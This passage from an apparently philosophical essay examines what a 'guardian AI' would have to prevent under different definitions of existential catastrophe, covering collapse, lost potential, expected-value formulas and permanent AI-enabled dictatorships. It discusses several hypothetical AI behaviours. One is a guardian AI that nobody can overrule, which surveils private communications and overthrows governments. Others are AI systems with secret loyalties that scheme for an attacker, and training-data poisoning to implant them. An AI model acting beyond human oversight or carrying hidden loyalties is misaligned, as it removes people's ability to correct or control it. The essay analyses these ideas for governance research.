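If these estimates are roughly right, perhaps one in ten or twenty very severe collapses would be permanent. A guardian AI would have to act before the collapse, when it could not know whether the collapse would be permanent. Greaves points out more generally that if existential catastrophe means an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, nobody can be certain beforehand which events qualify.

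She prefers to define it by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the future's expected value, and she suggests that "large" might mean 50 or 90 per cent. This solves the problem of hindsight, but a collapse with a 90 per cent chance of full recovery would not count as an existential catastrophe, because it removes only about a tenth of the expected value. An AI told to prevent only existential catastrophes could therefore let the collapse happen, while one told to reduce existential *risk* would try hard to stop it because of the 10 per cent chance of losing almost everything.

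Most people who worry about permanent collapse would want the second AI. Bostrom took that view of nuclear war in 2002, when he wrote that an existential risk exists if we cannot be sure humanity would survive. But an AI this cautious would guard against every collapse large enough to leave recovery in doubt, so it would have to concern itself with much of what governments do.

The added threats would begin with war between great powers. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) fed estimates of the smoke from burning cities into models of climate, crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people the remaining food could support. They found that more than five billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan. Bostrom had given a war between India and Pakistan as an example of a war too small to be an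 existential risk. The US National Academies' 2025 report on the environmental effects of nuclear war found large gaps in knowledge about how fires would affect food supplies, so the actual death tolls could be much higher or lower.

Even if a nuclear war killed five billion people, about three billion would remain, far more than Rodriguez thought necessary for survival. A cautious AI would still not risk such a war, because little is known about whether the survivors could rebuild. To be sure of preventing one, it would have to be able to disable nuclear arsenals, including those of countries that keep them to deter a stronger neighbour. This would change the balance of power between states, and the AI might then have to choose between protecting the weaker country itself and letting it be conquered.

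Food and power systems are harder to supervise because many small causes can make them fail. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a certain type of complexity can make a society fragile enough to create catastrophic or even existential risk, and that such risks receive less attention than simple scenarios. Rodriguez reported that some experts thought civilisation could well collapse if half the population died, or even fewer, because efficient global supply chains cope badly with large shocks. Most of those she interviewed, however, thought it extremely unlikely that every critical system would fail everywhere. An AI that took the more pessimistic view seriously would monitor grain stocks, ports and electricity networks, and might order companies to keep reserves they would rather not pay for.

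The AI would supervise climate policy too, though the evidence that warming alone could bring down civilisation is weak. In a passage quoted in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), MacAskill finds it hard to see how even very severe warming could lead directly to collapse, since temperate regions would suffer less and richer countries could adapt. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* gives more reason for concern, citing an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system where change could become self-sustaining. The assessment found that six were highly likely to reach that point at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. That is still far from showing that civilisation would fall. But under the collapse reading, warming's effect on recovery matters as much as its role in causing a collapse. A cautious AI would therefore have two reasons to care about a coal-fired power station, which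 warms the climate in which survivors would have to farm and burns the fuel they would need to rebuild.

### Guaranteeing recovery instead

The AI could avoid most of this interference if it could guarantee that humanity would recover from any collapse. A war or famine that brought down civilisation would then no longer be an existential catastrophe under the collapse reading, and the AI could leave people free to make the mistakes that lead to such a collapse.

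The AI would need to store seeds and instructions in many places, and to keep people as well as books, because many skills can be learned only by practice. Placing refuges on different continents would apply Rodriguez's point about independence. If ten refuges each had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would fail would be about 1 in 1,000. The AI might also forbid mining in a few shallow coalfields.

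The AI's help after a collapse would probably matter more than anything stored beforehand. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in roughly fifty years, largely by using methods that other countries had already developed. Survivors taught by a superintelligent AI might do as well if its computers and power supply survived the collapse. If that equipment did survive, humanity could recover from almost any collapse unless the AI declined to help.

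Guaranteeing recovery from a collapse would require far less action than preventing one. The AI would leave arsenals, trade and most energy policy alone, and would need only some land, supplies and willing residents. Its monitoring would fall by less. The collapse reading still includes extinction, so the AI would have to look for engineered plagues as closely as before. It would also have to monitor the climate, since a seed bank is of little use if crops cannot grow, and protect the refuges from any pathogen that could reach all of them.

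The guarantee might also conflict with leaving people alone. Some survivors could blame technology for the disaster and choose to remain farmers. If their descendants never changed course, civilisation would never recover by the industrial standard, and an AI required to guarantee recovery would have to push them to industrialise. A better mandate would guarantee only that people could rebuild if they wanted to, which would mean accepting that some collapses might be permanent by choice.

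This approach fails the people who die in the collapse and those born before the recovery. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill five billion people, even though the AI had foreseen the war and could have stopped it. The AI's stores and refuges would not help them. Bostrom stressed that calling a catastrophe endurable does not make it acceptable, but a mandate built on the distinction would permit such a catastrophe.

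Anyone who wants the AI to stop that war should therefore write mass death into the mandate rather than rely on the chance that civilisation might never recover. As *Extinction of the human species* notes, researchers have no single precise definition of a global catastrophe, so the mandate's author would have to choose a threshold, such as 10 million deaths or 10 per cent of the world's population. Either would protect living people without requiring a forecast of the next 10,000 years. The choice would matter a great deal, because the lower threshold would have brought a guardian AI into both world wars and the COVID-19 pandemic.

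## Adding any drastic loss of humanity's potential

The potential reading would also require a guardian AI to prevent outcomes in which nobody dies early and civilisation keeps running, but humanity permanently loses most of what it could have achieved. This reading usually draws on two definitions. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom wrote that an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers the two definitions essentially equivalent. Extinction would also destroy humanity's potential, so Ord need not mention it separately, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for roughly what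 Bostrom describes as intelligent life that originated on Earth.

Neither definition gives a figure for how much potential humanity must lose. Ord describes a loss in which "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", and he counts a collapse with a remote chance of recovery as an existential catastrophe. Michael Aird, who quotes Ord's description in a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, would add "the vast majority" to the definition so that readers don't take it to mean total destruction.

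Humanity could lose its potential without any obvious disaster. Ord argues that if humanity could achieve far more than it has, permanently giving up technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child suffers nothing at the time but may lose most of the life they could have had. Bostrom suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might also qualify. A guardian AI might therefore have to block a treaty that permanently banned human enhancement, even if every country had signed it willingly.

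### Why the lost future should count

The main argument for the potential reading begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

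The extra deaths are only 1 per cent of the population, so they can't explain a difference that large. The difference comes from the loss of everyone who would have lived later and everything they would have done. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, calls a version of this view "Opportunity Cost", on which extinction is bad because of the welfare that humanity would otherwise have achieved, provided that the balance of happy and unhappy lives stays favourable. On that view, the argument for counting permanent collapse also applies to any other event that removes as much of the future.

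In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example in which the extinction reading seems to pick out the wrong event. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone starves. They argue that the worst damage happened when the regime took over, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. A guardian AI that followed the extinction reading would allow the takeover and later protect the regime from the supervolcano.

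Bostrom also estimates how much humanity could lose. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. If people settled the reachable universe, he estimates there could be at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of human life, or about 10<sup>32</sup> lives of a century each. Even with a 1 per cent chance of that, the expected number of lives would be about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a permanent ban on leaving the Earth would prevent nearly all of them. A guardian AI that valued the future by adding up lives would have to treat the ban as seriously as a plague that killed everyone, though many people would doubt the calculation rather than fear the ban.

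Bostrom also argues, without relying on these sums, that people may be badly confused about what is valuable and unable to imagine the best outcomes, so they have good reason to preserve their ability to find out and to change course. A permanent dictatorship would destroy that ability, whatever the right answer turned out to be. This argument is a better basis for a guardian AI's mandate, because people who want very different futures could all want to keep the choice open. It isn't wholly neutral, though, because Bostrom thinks humanity should aim for much greater intelligence, better global coordination and more powerful technology, and an anarcho-primitivist would reject at least the last of these.

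### What "potential" could mean

Ord deliberately leaves open how the futures available to humanity determine its potential. A guardian AI would have to settle this to apply the definition, and Greaves considers three ways to do so.

Potential could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. In this sense it can fall but never rise, since a future that has become impossible stays impossible. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party and so loses the chance of a lifelong relationship with a person they would have met there. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that drastically lowered the value of humanity's best remaining future.

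She rejects this meaning for two reasons. The first is that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. The person who skipped the party might meet their soulmate some other way, and a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom after extinction. If so, even extinction would leave humanity's potential intact. A defender could count only realistic possibilities, but deciding which are realistic means asking how probable they are, so the definition would no longer depend on possibility alone.

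Her other reason is a case she calls "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which people have only about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing a dictatorship. The best future is still possible, because they might succeed and go on to achieve it. Humanity's potential, in the sense of the best future still open to it, has therefore hardly fallen, yet the takeover is surely the kind of event the definition ought to include.

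The same measure can also make a mandate too demanding. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1,000 and the probability-weighted average of all possible futures is 100. If humanity then settled permanently into a pleasant but limited world worth 60, the value of the best future open to it would fall by 94 per cent. A guardian AI using this measure would have to prevent that world, even though it would be worth 60 per cent of the average.

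Potential could instead mean how well the future would go, on average, if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too, because many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because people do not behave well. If everyone in a world dictatorship acted as well as possible, the dictators would give up power, so the dictatorship would not count as a drastic loss of potential under this definition.

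Greaves wanted a definition useful to researchers, and she does not discuss an advantage this meaning has for a guardian AI. An AI that protected what people *could* achieve would leave them free to waste their opportunities. If a democracy lost interest in science but could take it up again whenever it liked, the AI would have nothing to prevent. To cover the dictatorship, the mandate could assume ideal conduct only from the people under the regime's control, who might have no good options left. But the AI would then have to decide whose bad choices are a threat and whose are theirs to make, which is unclear when a majority votes away the rights of a minority or of its own grandchildren.

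That leaves the future's expected value, the probability-weighted average, which includes the chance that people will behave badly. Greaves concludes that "potential" should mean this, and that it would be clearer to drop the word and define existential catastrophe by expected value.

### The definition by expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed such a definition in 2015. They noticed that Bostrom's wording gives no clear answer when a regime takes over and leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. The takeover seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people have the usual reasons to avoid it. But if people did escape, the loss would not have been permanent, and it would be odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. They argued that potential "isn't binary", and that a takeover can destroy most of it without destroying it all. They therefore defined an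 existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

Greaves makes this more exact by using extinction as the measure. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. In symbols, an event C qualifies if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where E is the expected value before the event, E(C) is the expected value if C happens, and E(X) is the expected value if humanity immediately goes extinct.

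Subtracting E(X) removes any value that does not depend on humanity. Suppose that happy aliens in a distant galaxy add 1,000 to the value of every possible future. If a dictatorship reduced humanity's contribution from 100 to 5, the total would fall from 1,100 to 1,005, a seemingly minor loss of less than 9 per cent. Subtracting the 1,000 that would remain after extinction shows that the dictatorship would destroy 95 per cent of the value humanity could lose.

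Greaves states that her approach assumes early extinction would be enormously bad. An AI that stopped believing this would get absurd results from the formula. If the AI came to expect a future worth −10, with extinction still worth 0, the right-hand side would be negative, and an event that changed nothing would count as an existential catastrophe. The AI's mandate would need a safeguard against this, perhaps a fixed instruction to treat humanity's survival as good.

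### A dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch

The formula can be applied to the narrow escape hatch with some made-up numbers. Let the future be worth 100 in expectation before the takeover, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If people overthrow the regime, their prospects return to 100, and if they never do, the future is worth 5. With a 1 per cent chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is

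0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95

The takeover has destroyed 94.05 per cent of what extinction would have destroyed, so it is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50 or 90 per cent, the two figures Greaves suggests. But the best possible future is worth as much as before, because people can still reach it through the escape hatch.

Greaves accepts a vague α because the idea of an existential catastrophe is also vague. A guardian AI would need a more definite α, because the choice of α makes a large difference when escape is more likely. Only the chance of escape varies in the table.

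| Chance of escape | Expected value after the takeover | Share lost | Catastrophe if α is 90%? | Catastrophe if α is 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95 | 94.05% | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 9.75 | 90.25% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 14.5 | 85.5% | No | Yes |
| 40% | 43 | 57% | No | Yes |
| 60% | 62 | 38% | No | No |

With α at 90 per cent, the AI would not block any regime that people had more than about a 5 per cent chance of escaping. Lowering α to 50 per cent would require it to stop even takeovers that people had nearly an even chance of reversing on their own. Ord's phrase "very little remains" suggests a figure closer to 90 per cent. At either figure, the definition would exclude an event that made the whole future 5 per cent worse, a limit that *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticises.

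Measuring losses as fractions also moves the baseline after each catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if a regime takes over and the hope of escape later disappears, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes, because each event destroys most of the expected value that was left. This is true only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. If it is worth 0, losing the hope of escape reduces the expected value from 1 to 0, which is a total loss. If it is worth 5, the expected value falls from 5.95 to 5, a loss of only 16 per cent. An AI that had failed to stop the takeover would therefore have to protect the hope of escape from a dreadful regime, but not from one that was somewhat less bad.

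The AI would also not have to free people from the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", and escaping from the regime would be one. The AI's job would be to prevent great losses, not to bring about great improvements, so an AI built after the takeover might have nothing left to prevent.

Greaves discusses a related puzzle. If everyone already knows that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, an evaluator in 2023 has already allowed for it, so supposing that it happened lowers expected value no further. She suggests that the takeover was still an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence people had beforehand. This justifies calling it a catastrophe in retrospect, but doesn't help the people living under the regime. If the AI is supposed to help them, its mandate must cover reversing catastrophes as well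 as preventing them.

### When nobody notices the catastrophe

In Greaves's "secret lock-in" example, a world dictatorship is permanent, but only its inner core knows this. She argues that the existential catastrophe happens when the regime takes over, even though nobody outside the inner core can tell that it has happened.

Suppose that the subjects, given everything they know, put the chance of overthrowing the regime at 70 per cent. With the same values as before, they would value the future at 71.5 and conclude that the takeover had reduced their prospects by 28.5 per cent. By their estimate, it would not be an existential catastrophe even if α were 50 per cent. A guardian AI that had discovered the regime's secret would value the future at 5 and put the loss at 95 per cent.

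Both could be applying the formula correctly, because it uses probabilities based on evidence, and an AI would often have evidence that people lacked. People would agree that a *permanent* dictatorship was an existential catastrophe, but would not know that they were living in one. The AI might therefore have to overthrow, or preferably prevent, a government that most people reasonably expected to deal with themselves, and those people might be unable to check the AI's reasons.

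Secret lock-in also shows that the formula can wrongly count bad news as a catastrophe. If the subjects learned that the regime was permanent, their estimate would drop from 71.5 to 5, a fall of 93 per cent. An AI that simply tracked their estimates would class the discovery as an existential catastrophe and would have a reason to hide the truth from them. Greaves thinks this classification might be harmless in practice, because people probably cannot make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. That is less reassuring when an AI controls what people hear, since it could let through only the good news.

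Her solution is to count only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. She uses counterfactual imaging, which means taking each way the world might be and working out what would follow if the event happened there. The subjects would find true evidence of permanence in worlds where the regime is permanent, and misleading evidence in worlds where it is not. Finding evidence does not make a regime permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 30 per cent, the expected value stays at 71.5, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

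Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem another way, by using objective probabilities rather than anyone's estimates. Greaves illustrates the idea with President Kennedy's judgement that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". On this approach, a takeover is a catastrophe if it lowers the objective chance of recovery, whatever people believe. Greaves objects that such chances may depend on whether one describes the world in terms of, for example, chemistry, psychology or social science, and she mildly prefers to rely on evidence. The two approaches might differ little in practice for a guardian AI, since it could only estimate objective chances from the evidence it had.

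### Forecasting the whole future

An AI that followed the potential reading could not wait for visible harm. Ord says a climate catastrophe would occur at the point of no return, even if the disaster itself came much later. A dictatorship might likewise become permanent while its subjects were still fairly comfortable. Bostrom argues that people must anticipate existential catastrophes because nobody gets a second chance to learn from one. He adds that speculative fears could become an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties, and that imperfect attempts at foresight could increase existential risk overall.

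The AI would therefore have to estimate in advance whether a loss would be permanent, and small errors could change its conclusion. Bostrom notes that when an analysis gives a very low probability, the chance that the analysis is wrong may matter more than the figure itself. Suppose the AI calculates a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping a regime, but also sees a 5 per cent chance that its analysis is badly flawed, in which case escape is as likely as not. The overall chance of escape is then about 2.6 per cent, and the takeover is a catastrophe with α at 90 per cent. If the chance of a serious flaw is 15 per cent, the chance of escape rises to about 7.6 per cent and the takeover no longer qualifies, so whether the AI removes a government could depend on how much it trusts its own political analysis.

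The AI would also have to estimate how good the future would be with and without the regime. Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents the value of humanity over time as a curve. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the area between two curves is the value of changing from one to the other. To apply the formula, the AI would have to work out many such curves for the world with and without the event, and weight each by its probability.

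Greaves gives an example in which somebody helps a stranger across the road, which changes who is later born and leads, a century afterwards, to a permanent dictatorship. If an existential catastrophe were any event that actually caused a drastic loss of humanity's potential, helping the stranger would be one. The expected-value definition avoids this because nobody could have predicted the result, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster. But a superintelligent AI could predict more than people can. As its forecasts improved, more apparently harmless events could count as catastrophes that it had to prevent, even if the wording of its mandate stayed the same.

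If existential catastrophe means only extinction, new technologies would keep adding dangers for the AI to block, but each would be a way for everyone to die. If the definition also includes any drastic loss of humanity's potential, the AI would have to forecast humanity's whole future to identify the dangers. It could classify a constitution, a treaty or a religious revival as an existential catastrophe or as harmless, depending on what it expected to follow over millions of years.

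## Permanent dystopia and what stopping it requires

Under the potential reading, a guardian AI would have to prevent any dictatorship that would be permanent. No dictatorship has yet proved permanent, so the size of this task depends on why past ones ended and whether future ones would end for the same reasons.

### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, considered whether a totalitarian regime could take over the world and last. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he pointed out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. Caplan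 asked whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world has been lucky.

His answer connects the deaths of rulers with competition from outside. A regime survives its founder only if the next leaders are equally committed. But while freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn demoralises them. As the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours summarises the argument in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, new leaders who learned how other countries lived had the knowledge and the incentive to govern differently. Official doctrine then drifted, as when Khrushchev dismantled much of Stalin's system.

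Popular revolt plays a smaller part in Caplan's account. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2*, a discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, he observes that the Baltic republics showed little resistance until Gorbachev had given up control of Eastern Europe. He expects quarrels within the ruling party to destabilise most totalitarian regimes.

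This theory rests on a handful of cases, and North Korea fits it badly. The Kim family has passed power down twice, with a much richer and freer country next door. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more, and admitted on Econlib (2008) that this took a lot of guesswork. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of *perpetual* totalitarianism is much lower, since most long-lasting regimes would still end.

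The two estimates are about different events, and a guardian AI would need to know which one matters. Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says that a dystopia need not last for millions of years to be an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. He calls a dystopia a dark age if all our chances remain when it ends. A regime could therefore meet Caplan's thousand-year standard and still not be something the AI had to stop.

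### How advanced AI could remove each cause

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can do, could remove the usual causes of political change. The simplest of these is a ruler's death. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have ruled indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, which would presumably have disagreed less than his real colleagues did.

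A regime could also outlast its rulers by making an AI the guardian of its doctrine. MacAskill takes this argument from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It could do so in four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
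2. It puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds all military and police machines to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that newer AIs, which change as they learn, still have the same goals.

The last step prevents drift. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

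Revolt would become harder because rulers would no longer need soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and they might not need workers either. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that AI could let a country compete without healthy and empowered citizens. Better lie detectors would help a regime keep doubters out of office. A regime might even design its future subjects to approve of it, and MacAskill notes that it would then not need to watch them. Ord is less certain whether technology will help regimes or rebels more, since rebels have also gained tools, such as encrypted messages.

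Outside competition would end if one power ruled the world. MacAskill thinks this is fairly likely if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, because a small lead could soon become decisive. Outside competition could also end with several powers left, if weapons made every country much easier to defend than to conquer.

All this depends on rulers being able to give an AI a goal that it keeps. If they failed, the AI might preserve something that nobody had chosen. The argument also shows only what rulers could do, and a dictator might decide to give up power. MacAskill's evidence about motives is historical. Many rulers have tried to make their beliefs permanent but lacked the means. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, for example, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350.

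A new regime would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure 20 more, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 95 per cent chance of success, the regime would have about a 60 per cent chance of completing ten stages and lasting more than 10,000 years. Bostrom's ten-year Reich, which he classed as endurable, could be the first stage of such a regime. A guardian AI that waited for proof that a regime was permanent might therefore act too late to stop it.

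### How much this century could settle

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. This definition allows the world to keep changing after lock-in. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence. Either country's system of government might change greatly over time, but the outcome could still have a lasting effect on how good the future is.

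He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. Suppose, for example, that the future has an equal chance of being worth 100 or nothing. If this century's events moved the chance of the good outcome to either 79 or 21 per cent, they would remove about a third of the variance, and most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100.

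The figure is MacAskill's judgement, and it is not the probability of a dystopia, because good institutions can reduce uncertainty as much as bad ones. But he attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover, so on his view a guardian AI following the extinction reading would ignore most of what is likely to be settled this century.

He also doubts that extinction is as uniquely final as it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens about an even chance of settling our part of the universe. This is little comfort to someone who cares about humanity in particular, but for an impartial observer it narrows the difference in badness between human extinction and humanity losing control of its future.

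### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how such a regime might begin. People who seize a state have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others could refuse. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Davidson, lists three ways it could happen:

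- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders openly deploy AI systems that obey them personally, for example in an army, and then use them to cancel an election.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody builds a hidden allegiance into AI systems that governments and companies go on to use, and the systems later help that person take over.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan, persuade or develop weapons.

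The same episode puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over 30 years. Such a coup would be an existential catastrophe only if it spread to the whole world and became permanent.

Power could also become concentrated without one. Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a United States in which elections continue and voters, who are getting richer, choose whoever offers them the most. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a similar danger in economic terms, an unlikely outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

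Work in 2026 has made these ideas more precise. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration of power as acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment, so a group must gain power, take it from others and make its position last. MacAskill and Assadi describe how people who hold political power shape the institutions that keep them in it. *PowerBench* tests how far language models help users who want to shift power, and whether the help depends on who is asking, in which language and whom the request affects. It does not measure whether that help leads to concentrated power.

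Secret loyalties are harder to test for. *AI Integrity* (June 2026) describes the worst case as a model that schemes for an attacker in many kinds of situations, without needing a particular phrase or event to trigger it. The paper judged that models could not yet do this but might soon be able to.

AI companies have rules against helping people seize power illegitimately. These rules could prevent some coups, but the people most able to carry one out may also be able to change them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards that had become inconvenient. This risk is perhaps the best argument for making a guardian AI that no government or company can overrule responsible for preventing coups.

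### What the AI would have to watch

A guardian AI would have to know who commands the world's armies, police forces and leading AI systems, and whether anyone in the chain of command could still refuse an order. To check the AI systems, it would have to look inside the companies that make them. According to *AI Integrity*, attackers would mainly implant hidden loyalties by tampering with the data used to train a model, so the guardian would have to inspect training data as well as finished models. Somebody would also have to inspect the guardian, since a hidden loyalty in it would defeat the arrangement.

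Changes to constitutions are easier to follow because governments usually publish them, but Hadshar's oligarchs would not need to change the constitution. To detect these oligarchs, the AI would have to compare the official distribution of power with the real one, which would probably mean reading the private messages of politicians, executives and major investors.

Early claims to resources in space are the strangest item on the list. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be so easy to defend that the first owners could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. A finders-keepers rule would leave nearly everything to whoever was strongest at the time, while an auction would leave it to the richest. A guardian AI might therefore have to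 treat a harmless launch or a routine treaty on property rights as a possible turning point in history. This is very speculative, but if it is right, a guardian that ignored these early claims could not correct the mistake later.

This monitoring would involve fewer people than the search for engineered plagues, but it would be more politically sensitive because the AI would know every government's secrets.

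### Three rules for what it may stop

The AI's scope of action depends on what counts as an unacceptable regime. Its mandate could use one of three rules:

- **The violence rule:** stop only violent seizures of power.
- **The removal rule:** stop any regime that its people could not remove.
- **The division rule:** keep power divided, so that no group can dominate the rest.

| Case | Violence rule | Removal rule | Division rule |
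|---|---|---|---|
| Officers use military AI to seize a world government | Stop | Stop if nobody could remove them | Stop |
| Oligarchs gain control while elections continue | Allow | Stop if voters could not remove them | Stop |
| Several dictatorships, each permanent at home, balance one another | Allow if they arose peacefully | Stop | Allow |
| Rebels take up arms against a permanent dictator | Stop the rebels | Allow | Allow unless the rebels would dominate |
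| A population freely votes for a permanent world regime | Allow | Stop it from becoming permanent | Stop |

The violence rule is the easiest to apply and interferes least with ordinary politics. But it does not prevent a quiet takeover, and once a dictator is in power, it protects the dictator from the people. The rule would suit a world in which only force could make a regime permanent, but AI makes it much less likely that force is the only way.

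The division rule would let the guardian AI act early, because it would only have to notice that one group was becoming too strong, not predict whether a regime would last. But the rule would require constant interference. If one country's AI companies drew far ahead, the guardian might have to slow them down or make them share their technology, even if the country was democratic and had threatened nobody. It would also have to forbid a world government that voters could dismiss, though 80,000 Hours thinks greater global unity might help people deal with catastrophic risks. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain why the available means of correcting it would fail, which is a reason to doubt that concentration alone should justify action.

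The removal rule tests for that failure, so it comes closest to targeting what the potential reading is meant to prevent. Its weakness is that the AI has to predict, perhaps decades ahead, when a regime will become impossible to remove. A sensible mandate might treat concentrated power as a reason to watch a group closely, and the loss of any means of removing the group as the reason to act.

A harder test is a free vote in which most of the world's people, after an open debate, choose a government whose leaders nobody can ever remove, with AI systems to enforce the choice. They might do it out of fear. Caplan warned that exaggerated worries about doomsday could become the excuse for a world government that then turned totalitarian. Under the violence rule, the guardian AI would accept the result and later put down any armed revolt by the voters' grandchildren. Under the division rule, it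 would reject the result but would accept the same vote in one country among many, even though that country's citizens would be just as trapped.

Under the removal rule, people could have the leaders and laws they voted for, but the AI would not let them make the arrangement permanent. This overrides a free majority, on the grounds that the voters are also deciding for children and people not yet born, who had no vote, and for their own future selves, who may think differently. The rule becomes less clear if the regime can design the next generation to be content. Those citizens might keep the legal power to dismiss their rulers but never want to use it. The AI would have to decide whether they could really remove their government, and it could not settle that by asking them.

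### Protecting the ability to reverse decisions

Someone could object that the removal rule would make an AI the judge of every constitution, with no way to appeal its decisions. All constitutions make some things hard to change. Three-quarters of the states must ratify any amendment to the US Constitution, and Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon the principle of human dignity. An AI that decided which of these provisions were legitimate would be doing much more than blocking threats.

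A defender could reply that the AI need only protect people's ability to reverse decisions, without judging whether their constitution is good. It would check that people had a procedure they could use in practice to change their laws and leaders, and that the army, the police and the AI systems would obey the result. A foolish or unjust law would pass this test if people could repeal it. Bostrom's argument for keeping humanity's choices open supports this standard.

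This is a good reply to most of the objection. The AI would still have to decide how difficult a reversal could be before it no longer counted as possible, but it could use a fixed threshold. For example, it might accept an arrangement that a three-quarters majority could reverse and reject one that required unanimity to reverse.

The reply fails when a permanent decision is a good one. Suppose that people abolish slavery and build the ban into every police and military machine, so that no future majority can bring slavery back. The standard of reversibility would require the guardian AI to undo this and keep the legal route back to slavery open, which few people would want. MacAskill notes that it can seem morally reckless *not* to lock in one's values when the alternative is to risk a fascist takeover later.

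The defender could make an exception for permanent rules that protect people's power to take part in future decisions. Slaves have no such power, so a permanent ban on slavery would preserve reversibility on the whole. The exception would also cover a permanent ban on killing everyone, but not a permanent ban on torturing animals, because animals never had a say in making laws. Making every ban expire unless people renewed it would not help much either, because the victims would be unprotected whenever a majority chose not to renew it.

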